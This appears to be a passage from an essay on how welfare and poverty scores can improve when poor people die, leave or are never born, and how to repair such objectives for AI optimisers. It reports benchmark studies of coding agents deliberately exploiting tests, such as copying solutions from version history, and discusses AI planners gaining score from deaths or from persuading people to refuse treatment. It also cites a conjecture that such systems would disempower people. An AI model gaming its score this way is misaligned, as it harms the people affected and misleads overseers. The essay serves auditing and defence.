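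In the paper's simplest case, a model outputs a single number. Users in group A want −1, users in group B want +1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the model's number and the one they want. Suppose group A has 600 users and group B has 400, no new users arrive, and the share of each group that stays is e^(−loss). Average loss is lowest when the model's number is the mean of what its current users want.

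| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in group A | 600 | 316 | 256 |
| Users in group B | 400 | 95 | 9 |
| Model's number | −0.20 | −0.54 | −0.93 |
| Loss in group A | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Loss in group B | 1.44 | 2.37 | 3.74 |
| Average loss, current users | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Average loss, original 1,000 users | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.50 |

The average loss among current users falls by more than 80%, while almost three quarters of the users leave. Part of the improvement is real, since the model now suits group A almost perfectly. But if all 1,000 original users tried the third version, their average loss would be more than 50% higher than with the first.

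Each round of training minimises the model's loss on the people present, without accounting for who will still be there in the next round. It can therefore drive people away even though it isn't designed to.

Starting with equal groups doesn't prevent this. If both groups are the same size and newcomers exactly replace the people who leave, the model's number is 0 and both groups have a loss of 1. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this balance is unstable. With the retention formula above, a small difference in size grows by about 10% each round. If loss is the plain distance instead of its square, the model's number moves all the way to the value of whichever group is even slightly larger, and no retention formula can make the balance stable.

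### Training for the worst-served group

Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimising the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average loss across all users. They use distributionally robust optimisation because a company often doesn't know which groups its users belong to. This method minimises the average loss under the least favourable weighting of users, with a limit on how far the weights can depart from equal. Engineers choose the limit according to the smallest group they want to protect. No group of that size or larger can then have an average loss above this worst-case average.

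In practice, the method ignores every user whose loss is below a threshold and squares the amount by which each other user's loss exceeds it. With a threshold of 1, a user with a loss of 1.5 contributes 0.25 and a user with a loss of 3 contributes 4, so training concentrates on the users with the largest losses.

In the two-group example, minimising the larger of the two groups' losses keeps the model's number at 0 and everyone's loss at 1. Group B still shrinks, from 400 to 147 to 54, but it keeps its 40% share of users. By the third round only 135 users remain in total, compared with 265 under ordinary training, and average loss is 1.00 instead of 0.13. A company that judged the two methods by average loss or by the number of users would therefore choose ordinary training, which loses almost all of group B.

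The trade-off is severe here because no single number suits both groups. It was milder in a simulated classification task where one model could serve both groups fairly well. Ordinary training was accurate for both groups at first, but in most runs its accuracy for one group fell quickly after about 300 rounds. With worst-case training, accuracy for the minority stayed at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on people, using text autocompletion. They trained ten simple language models, five with each method, on 366,361 tweets. The share of tweets in African-American English ranged from 10% to 90%. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets, in either African-American or Standard American English, using one of these models. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answered whether they would keep using the system.

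For the minority dialect, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction and retention for the majority dialect fell only slightly. Surprisingly, minority users ended up more satisfied than majority users. Their comments suggest that people valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the loss the engineers minimised didn't quite match what users cared about.

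The study provides good evidence that worst-case training can improve a service for a minority, but weaker evidence about attrition. No workers left during the experiment. The researchers simulated later rounds by feeding the workers' answers into their formula, because a live experiment would have cost too much. They also grouped workers by the tweets they were given to copy, regardless of which dialect the workers spoke.

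An attacker can exploit worst-case training by creating fake users with very high losses, which the method will mistake for a neglected minority and give a lot of weight. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or university admissions, partly because the people it singles out may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Who stays, and why

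A recommender system can show different items to different people, so if it can tell two groups apart, it doesn't have to sacrifice one to serve the other. *Stay or Stray* (2026) gives a condition under which such a system eventually retains all the users in both groups. A list of numbers describes each user's characteristics, and each group has an average list. The condition is that the inner product of the two averages, adjusted for how much users vary within each group, stays negative whatever share of each group remains. An inner product is negative when two lists point in broadly opposite directions. A system that fails the condition may still keep both groups.

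Users can also leave because of how a platform shares out something scarce. Many dating platforms try to maximise the total number of matches, which favours popular users and leads unpopular ones to leave. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) proposes a ranking algorithm, MRet, that maximises the number of users who stay. In tests on synthetic data and on data from a major dating platform, it retained significantly more users than algorithms that maximised matches or fairness.

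A platform that maximises retention no longer gains by losing its least popular users. But retention is a poor measure of welfare when people have good reasons to leave. For example, unless a dating platform records why people leave, it counts a user who has found a partner as the same loss as one who has given up.

Worse treatment doesn't always lead to more departures. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) examines an online platform where a disparity between minority and other drivers shrinks. One possible explanation was that the minority drivers who fared worst had left, which would have been another form of the mortality paradox. To check, the researchers revisited the drivers' profiles in December 2018 and counted a driver as gone if no new reviews had appeared.

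New drivers were much more likely to leave than established ones. But minority drivers were generally less likely to leave than others, and there was no evidence that minority newcomers left more often than other newcomers. A lack of reviews is an imperfect sign that a driver has left, since the driver may have had fewer passengers. That error would tend to overstate departures among drivers whom passengers avoid, so it is unlikely to have hidden many minority departures.

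### Why an agent may end its own task

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Training is divided into episodes, and when an episode ends, so do its rewards, both positive and negative. If every further step would bring a negative reward, the agent does best by ending the episode, so it learns to do that as soon as it can.

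Suppose an agent manages ten years of care for the villager whose income is 2. Each year its designers give it a reward of −0.8, the negative of the villager's proportional shortfall from the poverty line. The table compares its total reward if the villager lives all ten years with its total if the villager dies after the first.

| Reward rule | Villager lives ten years | Villager dies after one year |
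|---|---|---|
| −0.8 a year, and the episode ends at death | −8.0 | −0.8 |
| −0.8 a year, then 0 for each year after death | −8.0 | −0.8 |
| −0.8 a year, then −0.8 for each year after death | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| −0.8 a year, then −1 for each year after death | −8.0 | −9.8 |
| +0.2 a year, and the episode ends at death | 2.0 | 0.2 |

After the death in the second, third and fourth rows, the episode continues in an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave. The state makes no difference if its reward is zero. Like the poverty score that a statistician gives the dead, it removes the advantage of an early death only if it is at least as bad as staying alive.

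In the last row, the designers have added 1 to each year's reward. If every episode lasted ten years, this would add 10 to both totals and wouldn't change which was higher. But when death ends an episode after one year, the change adds only 1 to that total and 10 to the other, which reverses the result. Where the designers set zero on the reward scale can therefore determine whether the agent learns to keep the villager alive, just as a critical level applied to each year of life can make a death count as an improvement.

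Positive rewards create the opposite problem. If the episode also ended when the villager escaped poverty, an agent that received 0.2 for each year of care would have a reason to keep the villager poor.

### Agents that disappear before their team does

In many simulations, several agents work together and some drop out early, for example when a robot's battery runs flat or a video game character dies. If the team shares a reward that arrives later, an agent that has dropped out never receives it and so can't learn whether its last actions helped. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the posthumous credit assignment problem.

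The usual solution is to put each missing agent in an absorbing state until the whole team finishes. This placeholder connects the agent to the team's later rewards and doesn't need to carry a penalty.

Cohen and colleagues advise against these placeholders because a network with a fixed number of inputs needs an input for every agent that might ever be present, and the system has to store and process data for agents that no longer do anything. If more than half the team has gone, most of that storage and processing is for absent agents. The same placeholder also has to represent very different outcomes, since a team may succeed or fail after losing a member.

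In one experiment, a neural network was trained to calculate the mean of up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, with a 0 in place of each missing number. The more numbers could be missing, the more training the network needed. A placeholder of 0.4 was a poor choice because it could also be a real number. A fictitious income for a dead person in a poverty survey can cause similar confusion if the data don't mark who has died.

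Their alternative, MA-POCA, trains agents with a separate network, called a critic, that estimates how much reward the team will still collect. The critic takes input only from agents that are still active, using attention, which can handle any number of inputs. An agent that drops out can still learn from its last action, because the critic's estimate at that moment includes the rewards the rest of the team is likely to receive later. MA-POCA significantly outperformed a standard method with absorbing states on tasks in which agents appear and disappear.

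This solves the learning problem but doesn't penalize the loss of an agent in itself. An agent can learn to sacrifice itself if that helps the team, which designers of robot teams often want. But if the shared reward were the average score of the active agents, losing a below-average member would raise it. MA-POCA would then be more effective at training agents to drop out, because it credits them with the improvement that follows.

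### AI systems that design economic policy

Researchers have also trained AI systems to act as a government, or planner, in small artificial economies. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) trains a planner to set income taxes for simulated workers who gather materials, trade and build houses. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to the COVID-19 pandemic. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), from Google DeepMind, trains a planner to win votes for how it shares out the returns on a common investment. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) gives another planner control of a shared pool of money. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues,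 2025), language models play both the planner and the workers.

| System | What the planner maximises | Population | Ways to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax (Zheng and colleagues) | Equality multiplied by total income | Four workers | None |
| Pandemic policy (Trott and colleagues) | A weighted sum of a health index and an economic index | The US population, with the dead still in the total | Death |
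| Voting game (Koster and colleagues) | Number of votes | Four players | None in the simulation |
| Common pool (Koster and colleagues) | Total money that players keep | Four players | A player may receive nothing, but stays in the total |
| LLM Economist (Karten and colleagues) | Sum of each worker's utility divided by income | Up to 100 workers | None |

The first score in the table improves when the poorest person disappears. Zheng and colleagues define equality as 1 − G × n/(n − 1), where G is the Gini coefficient and n is the number of people. Multiplying this by total income T gives

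T − D/(n − 1)

where D is the sum of the income differences between all pairs of people. For the village of ten, the score is 156 − 320/9, or 120.4. Without the villager on 2, it is 154 − 184/8, or 131.0, so the death raises it by 9%. It also rises, to 123.0, if the villager on 6 dies instead.

The planner couldn't exploit this because it always had the same four workers. The simulated workers learned to avoid tax by shifting income between tax periods, which is some evidence that learning agents would find such a loophole if one were available. The planner itself optimises whatever score it is given, so it offers no protection against a badly chosen one. A follow-up with the same short title, *The AI Economist* (2021), trained it on total utility as well as on equality times productivity, and it outscored the standard tax systems on both, though one of its leads, over the US federal tax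 schedule, was not statistically significant.

### Simulated deaths and exclusions

Deaths in the pandemic simulation don't improve its score. Each death lowers the health index and shrinks the workforce, which reduces total output. The economic index compares that output with a fixed level from before the pandemic. Output per living person would be a riskier measure, because in a real population it rises when someone who doesn't work dies.

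The planner can still accept deaths in exchange for output. A weight between 0 and 1 determines how much health counts, and Trott and colleagues chose the value that made the actual policies of 2020 and 2021 look best. With this weight, the learned policies imposed tighter restrictions at the start and relaxed them sooner. The simulated country had fewer deaths but higher average unemployment than under the actual policies, and its score was 4.7% higher. The simulation assumes that the pandemic and the policies affect everyone in the same way, so it can't show whether a policy shifts deaths onto the poor.

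In the voting game, each player receives between 2 and 10 coins a round and decides how many to invest. The investment grows by 60%, and the planner divides the proceeds. The planner learned from simulated players that imitated people. It then won 66%, 61% and 55% of real players' votes against three standard rules.

A planner's share of the vote can rise just because someone who opposes it leaves, though its total number of votes can't. If two of four players support the planner and one of the other two leaves, its share goes from 50% to 67%. In the experiments with people, Koster and colleagues excluded any game in which a player had stopped responding. Anyone who quit because they disliked a planner therefore cast no vote against it, which would bias the result if one planner drove away more people than its rival.

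A second planner learned from simulated players that maximised their own earnings. When the players started with unequal amounts, it paid mostly the three poorer ones and neglected the richest. Real players who began with the most coins soon stopped investing under this planner. Everyone ended up with less because these players had the most to contribute. If the planner had neglected someone with almost nothing to invest, the others would have lost little.

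The common-pool experiment comes closest to a test of exclusion. Four players receive money from a pool that starts at 200 units, and each decides how much to return. Returned money grows by 40%, but the pool can't exceed its starting size. A planner may give any player nothing. The planner maximises the money that all four keep over the whole game, so an excluded player contributes zero instead of dropping out of the score.

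Koster and colleagues compared the learned planner with three fixed rules in games of 40 rounds between real people:

| Rule | Games with at least one active player at the end | Games with all four still active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Shares in proportion to what each player returned | 60% | 0% |
| A mixture of the two | 30% | 30% |
| Learned planner | 65% | 36% |

Under the proportional rule, a player who once returned nothing never received anything again. The learned planner also excluded players who kept too much, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Players kept about 150% more money in total under the planner than under the proportional rule, and the money was spread more equally among them.

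These results show that a planner can learn to bring people back even when inclusion is not part of its objective. It did so because players who returned to the game helped to refill the pool. The score did not depend on how the money was distributed, so it would have been just as high if one player had kept the same total alone. A new planner trained on more data produced a larger total than a simple rule modelled on the first planner, but it distributed the money less equally, and players preferred the simple rule.

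LLM Economist has more varied workers, based on US census data, but none of them can leave. The workers and the planner all run on a language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In one experiment, the planner's taxes scored 93% higher than the US federal schedule, while a schedule the researchers found by systematic search scored 114% higher.

Dividing each worker's utility by income gives priority to the poor as long as utility is positive. But the utility formula subtracts the effort of working and, in one version, a penalty for dissatisfaction with the tax system, so utility can be negative. A worker with a utility of −1 and an income of 2 contributes −0.5 to the score, while one with the same utility and an income of 20 contributes −0.05. If workers could leave, losing the poorer one would raise the score by ten times as much. The weight is also undefined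 for anyone with no earnings, so the score would need a different one to cover people who are out of work.

Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly voted each other into power and kept their utility at around 8,000, while the third had about 25% less. If the third worker had been able to emigrate, average utility would have risen by about 9%, even though the two who stayed would have gained nothing.

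## Which repairs hold when an AI system optimises the score

An AI system that has the poverty rate as its objective searches for anything that lowers it, including things its designers never considered. A flaw that hardly matters when statisticians use the rate to describe what has happened can therefore become the main way the system improves its score.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of how advanced AI could affect growth and human survival, gives a reason drawn from earlier work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Suppose people need two goods to live but the system's objective includes only one. Supplying the other good uses resources and adds nothing to the score, so the system supplies as little of it as possible. A poverty rate similarly leaves out survival. Medicine for the poorest villager costs money and only keeps the village's rate at 30%, when it would fall if the villager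 died.

The repairs described so far make the score reflect survival again, some more completely than others. The village calculations below show what a system could still gain under each repair. They are original illustrations, not published results.

### How often models exploit a flawed score

The best current evidence comes from tests of AI agents, mostly on programming tasks. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing attempts to see whether the agent had done the task or had found another way to pass, such as copying the official solution from the project's version history. The table shows the share of passed tasks on one benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which a model deliberately exploited the test.

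| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

These percentages cover only the tasks that a model passed. A model that stops exploiting a task often fails it instead, so the task drops out of the denominator, much as a dead person drops out of a poverty rate. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had exploited 12 of those 13. But on the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's exploit rate was 67%, so the dropped tasks don't explain most of the fall to 11%. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because the agents' access to the internet and version histories also varied.

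Older models also vary widely. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ran from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns against pooling rates from different tests because the tests offer different opportunities for exploits. It does point to one suggestive comparison within a single test, between DeepSeek-V3's rate of 0.6% and the 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of V3 trained further by reinforcement learning.

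None of these models controlled anyone's welfare. The results show that models can find routes to a high score that the test's designers had missed, and that newer models sometimes take those routes far more often. The low rates of the latest models are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how a planner trained only to maximise a welfare score would behave, because such a planner has no other information about what its designers wanted.

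### Deaths past the age threshold

Inherited Deprivation ignores deaths above its age threshold, so with a threshold of 50, the death of the poorest villager at 60 still cuts the measure from 3/10 to 2/9. A higher weight on lost years (γ) makes no difference, because it applies only to people below the threshold.

The threshold also weakens the protection of younger people. Suppose the poorest villager dies at 30 and would otherwise have stayed poor and lived through age 79. At γ = 1, the index is 30% for the next 19 years with or without the death. After that it is 22% with the death and 30% without it. A system that minimises the sum of the index over all 49 years therefore gains from the death unless

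19 × (γ − 1)/10 > 30 × (3/10 − 2/9)

which requires γ to be above about 2.2. For a villager who dies at 48, only one lost year falls below the threshold, and γ would have to be above about 24.

Setting the threshold above any age that people reach removes this gain. But the index then counts a death at 95 as premature, so a system can improve its score by extending very old people's lives.

### Deaths that the score forgets

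Poverty-adjusted life expectancy (PALE) has no age threshold, but it can rise after a one-off death, as in the earlier epidemic example. With a normal life expectancy of 70 and θ = 0.5, PALE is 59.5 years before the poorest villager dies and 62.2 years once mortality has returned to normal. If the village judges a system by PALE on a fixed end date, the system scores higher when the villager dies before then.

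Adding up the yearly figures only delays the problem. If life expectancy dropped to 40 in the year of the death, PALE would be 34 that year, or 25.5 below normal. The gain of 2.7 in every later year would offset that loss in less than ten years.

Baland and colleagues intend PALE to describe conditions in a single year, so they accept that a war or disaster lowers it only briefly. That is reasonable for a descriptive measure, but it becomes risky if PALE is used as a target. Generated Deprivation also counts a death only in the year it occurs, while Inherited Deprivation keeps counting it until the year the person would have reached the age threshold.

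The drawback of a long memory is that the measure responds late. Inherited Deprivation doesn't change in the year of a death, so a system judged at the end of that year isn't penalised for it. When Baland and colleagues simulated a lasting fall in death rates from 2% to 1% at every age, Generated Deprivation dropped at once, but Inherited Deprivation took decades to adjust fully. A system scored on Inherited Deprivation over a five-year contract would get little credit for the lives it saved.

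A running total avoids both problems. It counts all the lost years in the year of the death, as Generated Deprivation does, and never resets. With a threshold of 80 and γ = 1, the death of the 30-year-old villager adds 49 lost years immediately. If the villager lived on in poverty, the total would rise by one a year and reach 49 only at age 79, so the death doesn't improve the total on any end date before then. The threshold has to be higher than 80 to cover people who live past that age.

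### People who are never born

Fixing the list of people before the system starts also removes the gain from a death, provided the dead keep a score at least as bad as the one they would have had if they had lived. Births are harder to handle. Suppose two babies are due in the village next year, one in a poor household and one in a household that isn't.

| Score | Both babies born | Only the better-off baby born |
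|---|---|---|
| Headcount ratio of everyone alive | 33% | 27% |
| Headcount ratio of the original ten | 30% | 30% |

A system scored on everyone alive could lower poverty by discouraging poor families from having children. Scoring it only on the original ten removes that incentive, but also removes any reason to pay for maternity care or avoid pollution that will harm next year's babies.

Adding each child to the list at birth gives the system a reason to look after children once they are born, but it also lets the system raise its score again by preventing poor births. A partial fix is to have a demographer outside the system forecast how many children each income group will have. If poor families then have half as many children as forecast, each of those children counts double. The system gains nothing from reducing the total number of poor births, although it could still gain by influencing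 which poor families have children. The method also needs some births in each group.

### Whose welfare counts

A fixed list leaves out future people by design, and no calculation can determine whether that is right. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers have to make three such decisions before an AI system can follow society's views: whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers can't leave these decisions to the system, because its answer would depend on whom it had already counted. In many countries, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

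Baum notes that the same problem of standing, or whose interests count, arises for systems with a fixed ethical goal, such as maximising welfare. About a quarter of people are under 15, and future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. Counting only the present generation could lead a system to use up resources and leave later generations with the damage. Robots that manage livestock and learn only from humans might treat animals worse than human farmhands do.

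AI systems may eventually have a claim to have their welfare counted too, and people can copy them in large numbers. Adding copies with high scores would lower average poverty without making anyone less poor, just as adding well-off newcomers does.

Measurement can also undo a repair. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, in which the yearly discount rate ranged from −6% to infinity. A system that learned an infinite rate from people's behaviour would give no weight to the years a death takes away after the present one, even if its formula counted every lost year.

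*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes a version of the mortality paradox in which deaths change the objective. If an AI system follows the values of everyone currently alive, someone can change its behaviour by killing the people who disagree with them. Baum imagines that one country builds such a system and another country destroys the first one's population, so the system then follows the attackers' values. Forced sterilisation and violence that keeps people from voting have similar effects.

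By the system's own standard, these killings are neutral, because the dead no longer have standing. Baum concludes that the system needs an ethical standard from outside the process. One proposed hybrid would mainly maximise total experienced welfare, but follow people's views where doing so would reduce that welfare only slightly. This protects people whose lives are going well, but maximising a total still gives the system a reason to create more such people.

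### Welfare functions that look alike

Small differences between formulas can decide whether a death improves the score. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers what a powerful AI might maximise. A total would lead it to the repugnant conclusion, while an average would make it prefer few people, which could mean anything from birth control to "outright killing". The study then combines these options in one formula, shown here without its terms for time and extinction risk:

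N^ν × u([Σ c_i^μ]^(1/μ))

Here c_i is what person i consumes, u turns consumption into welfare, and N is the number of people. The parameter ν (nu) sets how much population size matters, and a lower μ (mu) means more concern about inequality.

At μ = 1 and ν = 0, which the study presents as the average case, the formula adds up consumption instead of averaging it. The village's sum falls from 156 to 154 when the poorest villager dies, so the death counts as a loss. If μ is negative and ν is 0, removing anyone raises the score. At μ = −1, the expression in the brackets is 0.88 for the whole village, 1.56 without the poorest villager and 0.92 without one of the villagers on 20. A designer who chose μ to match public attitudes to inequality would also be deciding, perhaps without noticing, whether deaths improve the score.

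*When to Ask a Question* (2026), which studies when AI tools should ask users for more information, uses a similar family of welfare measures, ranging from the sum of people's utilities through their product, known as Nash welfare, to the utility of the worst-off. The units of measurement don't affect which option has the highest product when the group is fixed, but they do matter when people can leave. If the villager with an income of 2 dies, the product of the villagers' incomes halves. If incomes are instead expressed as multiples of the poverty line, that villager has 0.2, and the same death makes the product five times as large.

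Adding up the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives is safer, because a death that only takes away good years always lowers the total. However, someone has to forecast how a person's remaining years would go. If the system makes the forecast and predicts that a sick person's remaining years would have negative welfare, their death raises the score. The forecasts should therefore come from outside the system. Subtracting a positive critical level from each person's lifetime welfare reduces the incentive to create people, but it rewards preventing the birth of anyone whose lifetime welfare would fall below that level.

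### What a death has to cost

A neutral score for the dead isn't enough when a death frees money for others, as the village council's choice between medicine and an income supplement showed. If withholding one poor person's medicine frees enough money to lift k other people over the poverty line, the headcount ratio favours withholding it unless the dead person counts as more than 1 + k poor people.

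In the council's choice, k is 1, so the dead villager would have to count as more than two people. In a city where the same money could lift 50 people from 8 to 10, the dead person would have to count as more than 51. With the squared gap, each of those 50 people adds only 0.04, so the dead person's score would have to exceed 0.64 + 50 × 0.04, or 2.64, which is about four times the poorest villager's score while alive. A measure that gives little credit for small improvements therefore needs a much smaller penalty for a death.

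Some trades of this kind are defensible, since no health service spends unlimited amounts on one patient. But a designer rarely knows in advance how large k can get, and a capable system will search for the cases where k is largest.

The designer could make the penalty for death so high that nothing outweighs it. The system would then spend the village's entire food budget to delay one death by a day. It would also have a reason to keep treating a dying person who has asked it to stop.

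One answer is to keep the score from changing when someone refuses treatment. If the poorest villager refuses treatment and dies, the statistician keeps their squared shortfall of 0.64 in the count for as long as they would probably have lived. The squared gap stays at 0.084, so the system cannot improve its score by overriding the refusal.

This creates another way for people to drop out of the count, though. Refusing treatment still frees money, so the system could improve its score by persuading poor people to refuse. Baum points to earlier work on how poor people may adapt to poverty by wanting less, and Baland and colleagues cite evidence linking poverty to mental illness that leads to suicide. Better support might lead some people to accept treatment. Someone independent of the system should therefore confirm each refusal, and the system should get no credit for what it does with the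 money saved. If poor patients refuse treatment much more often than others with the same illness, the auditor should find out why.

### Separate limits on deaths and exits

Unlike a penalty, a limit prevents the system from accepting additional deaths in exchange for gains elsewhere. The system may maximise its score only with policies under which no more people die or leave than in an independent forecast.

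If a single limit on deaths covers everyone, the system can offset more deaths in one group with fewer in another. Suppose a town of 10,000 people expects 100 deaths a year. If the system prevents ten deaths among the rich, it can let ten more poor people die and still stay within the limit. The limits should therefore apply separately to each income and age group. If a limit allows more deaths than expected, the system can also use up the difference, as US schools can with the 5% of pupils who may miss a test without counting as failures. Someone also has to track what happens to people who leave, because a death can look like another kind of exit if a hospital sends a dying patient home or a town moves one across its border.

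Even limits set by group can fail to protect one person. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) contrasts total welfare with "uplift", which requires every type of person to do better with an AI system than alone. How well uplift protects the worst-off depends on how the designer defines a type. Suppose the three poor villagers count as one type, and a policy lets the poorest die and pays the supplement to the villager on 8. If the designer averages only the survivors' incomes, the type's average rises from 5.3 to 8 and the policy passes.

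Applying the condition to each named person closes that loophole but is often too strict, since a village with little money can't make everyone better off at once. A weaker condition, that the system must leave nobody worse off than they would have been without it, still rules out withdrawing care that someone would otherwise have had.

### Uncertain objectives

Limits can rule out some policies, but they don't determine how to choose among the rest. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have an objective that ranks every outcome. The argument starts from the impossibility theorems of population ethics. In one of them, due to Arrhenius, four plausible conditions together produce a circular ranking of populations, as in the example below.

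| Comparison | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ten people on 21 and 1,000 on 0.5 are at least as good as ten people on 20 | Adding good lives and making everyone else better off doesn't make things worse |
| 1,010 people on 0.9 are at least as good as ten on 21 and 1,000 on 0.5 | Equality at a lower level can make up for losses to a few, if enough people gain |
| 1,010 people on 1 are better than 1,010 on 0.9 | Everyone is better off |
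| Ten people on 20 are at least as good as 1,010 on 1 | Some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living |

The first three comparisons together imply that having the 1,010 people on 1 is better than having the ten on 20, which contradicts the fourth. Any complete ranking therefore violates at least one condition.

Eckersley considers several ways out and finds most of them wanting:

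- Designers could ignore the problem because today's systems have limited power. But the same conflicts already arise in small decisions, such as how a hospital allocates doctors' time.
- A system could learn its objective from people. If the result is still a complete ranking, the theorems apply to it too.
- Designers could set an exchange rate between total and average welfare. A rate that seems sensible for today's population could let the total swamp the average in a much larger one.
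- Designers could accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. Eckersley considers this irresponsible while there is no agreement on which one to accept.

Eckersley instead recommends an explicitly uncertain objective. In one version, the system can treat two outcomes as incomparable. At least two comparisons in the circle must be marked this way, because if only one were, the other three would still determine its answer. In the other version, the system assigns each comparison a probability of being right. Eckersley proves that in a circle of n comparisons, at least one must have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated, which is 25% for the four comparisons above.

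The system could then act only when one option is clearly more likely to be best, and otherwise ask a person. Eckersley conjectures that powerful systems whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, while those with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten many different goals. Neither conjecture has a proof.

Later work supports the theorems more than it supports the recommendation. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) groups Eckersley's argument with other impossibility results. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) constructs a ranking that avoids both conclusions, though by its own account only superficially, and confirms that no ranking can satisfy every desirable axiom. But Zuber and 28 colleagues say in their joint statement that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant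 conclusion. If they are right, choosing a complete ranking isn't as irresponsible as Eckersley claims.

Uncertainty also offers no protection if all the candidate objectives share the same flaw. Of the nine scores in the village's removal test, eight improve when the poorest villager dies. A system that gave each score equal weight would assign an 89% probability to the death being an improvement, and would have no reason to ask anyone. Designers can prevent this without an impossibility theorem by building in, as a certainty, that an outcome is worse if one person loses good years of life and nobody gains.

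### Leaving trade-offs to people

Real dilemmas remain when one person's survival requires large sacrifices from others, and it makes sense for the system to ask people about these cases. But a patient may die while the system waits for an answer, and Eckersley concedes that supervisors often miss important ethical principles.

Asking a group doesn't avoid the moral choice either. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views only moves the moral commitments elsewhere, often where they are hard to see. In the village, a majority vote on whether to buy the medicine would let the seven villagers on 20 decide for the other three. If the council held the vote again after the poorest villager had died, the person with the most to lose would no longer have a say.

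It is therefore better to settle the exchange rates in advance, with the people most at risk taking part. The system can then report deaths, exits and gains separately, and refer a case to a person when the agreed rates leave the answer unclear.

### The repairs compared

The table shows what happens to each score when a poor person leaves the count. "Gain" means that the score improves.

| Repair | Death that helps nobody else | Death that frees money for others | Expulsion | Never being born |
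|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (headcount ratio of the living) | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Inherited Deprivation, threshold 50, γ = 1 | Gain once they are or would have been 50 | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| PALE | Gain once mortality is back to normal | Gain once mortality is back to normal | Gain | Gain |
| Running total of poor and lost years, very high threshold | No gain | Gain if enough others benefit | Gain unless someone follows them | Gain |
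| Fixed list, the dead keep their expected score | No gain | Gain | No gain if someone follows them | No effect |
| Fixed list, death worse than any living score | Loss | Gain if enough others benefit | No gain if someone follows them | No effect |
| Lifetime total | Loss if the lost years were good | Gain if others gain more | No gain if someone follows them | Loss if the life would be good |
| Lifetime total with a positive critical level | Loss if the lost years were good | Gain if others gain more | No gain if someone follows them | Gain if the life would be below the level |
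| Limits on deaths and exits for each group | Blocked above the limit | Blocked above the limit | Blocked above the limit | Not covered |

No single repair in the table is safe in every column. The most robust combination is a fixed list of people with death scored below every living state, limits on deaths and exits for each group, and a separate check on births. With the list, a death no longer raises the score by itself, and the limits restrict deaths that would make improvements possible elsewhere.

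### A checklist for auditors

Luo and colleagues also repaired three of the flawed tasks they found, and what they learned applies to welfare scores. In one task, three models had downloaded the same answer from different websites, so blocking a single address would have done little. In another, the repair blocked the recorded exploit, but a model found a second copy of the protected material in a new run.

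1. Get the formula that the system actually optimises, not the one in the policy document. In one of the repaired tasks, a setting that exposed the answer was in a field the software never read, and editing it would have changed nothing.

2. List everyone whose welfare should count and fix the list before the system starts. Write down how births, migrants, animals and AI systems enter the score, and who made each decision.

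3. List what the system can influence, including records. Death registrations, addresses, consent forms and income forecasts should come from people who don't benefit from the score.

4. Run the removal test as described earlier, and include people on both sides of every age threshold. Repeat it for the end date and for several later years.

5. Find the person whose survival costs the most, and calculate how far the same money could raise the score elsewhere. If the score favours letting that person die, change the penalty or add a limit.

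6. Let a capable agent search for the highest score in a simulation where people can die, leave, refuse treatment or never be born. Read what it did as well as what it scored.

7. After each repair, replay the old exploit and then run a new search. Check that good policies still score well. When Luo and colleagues blocked the downloads in the task with three models, only one of nine new attempts passed, so an honest score may be much lower than the old one.

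8. Once the system is in use, publish deaths, exits, births and refusals of treatment by income group next to the score. Keep following people who leave, and keep the dead on the list after the contract ends.
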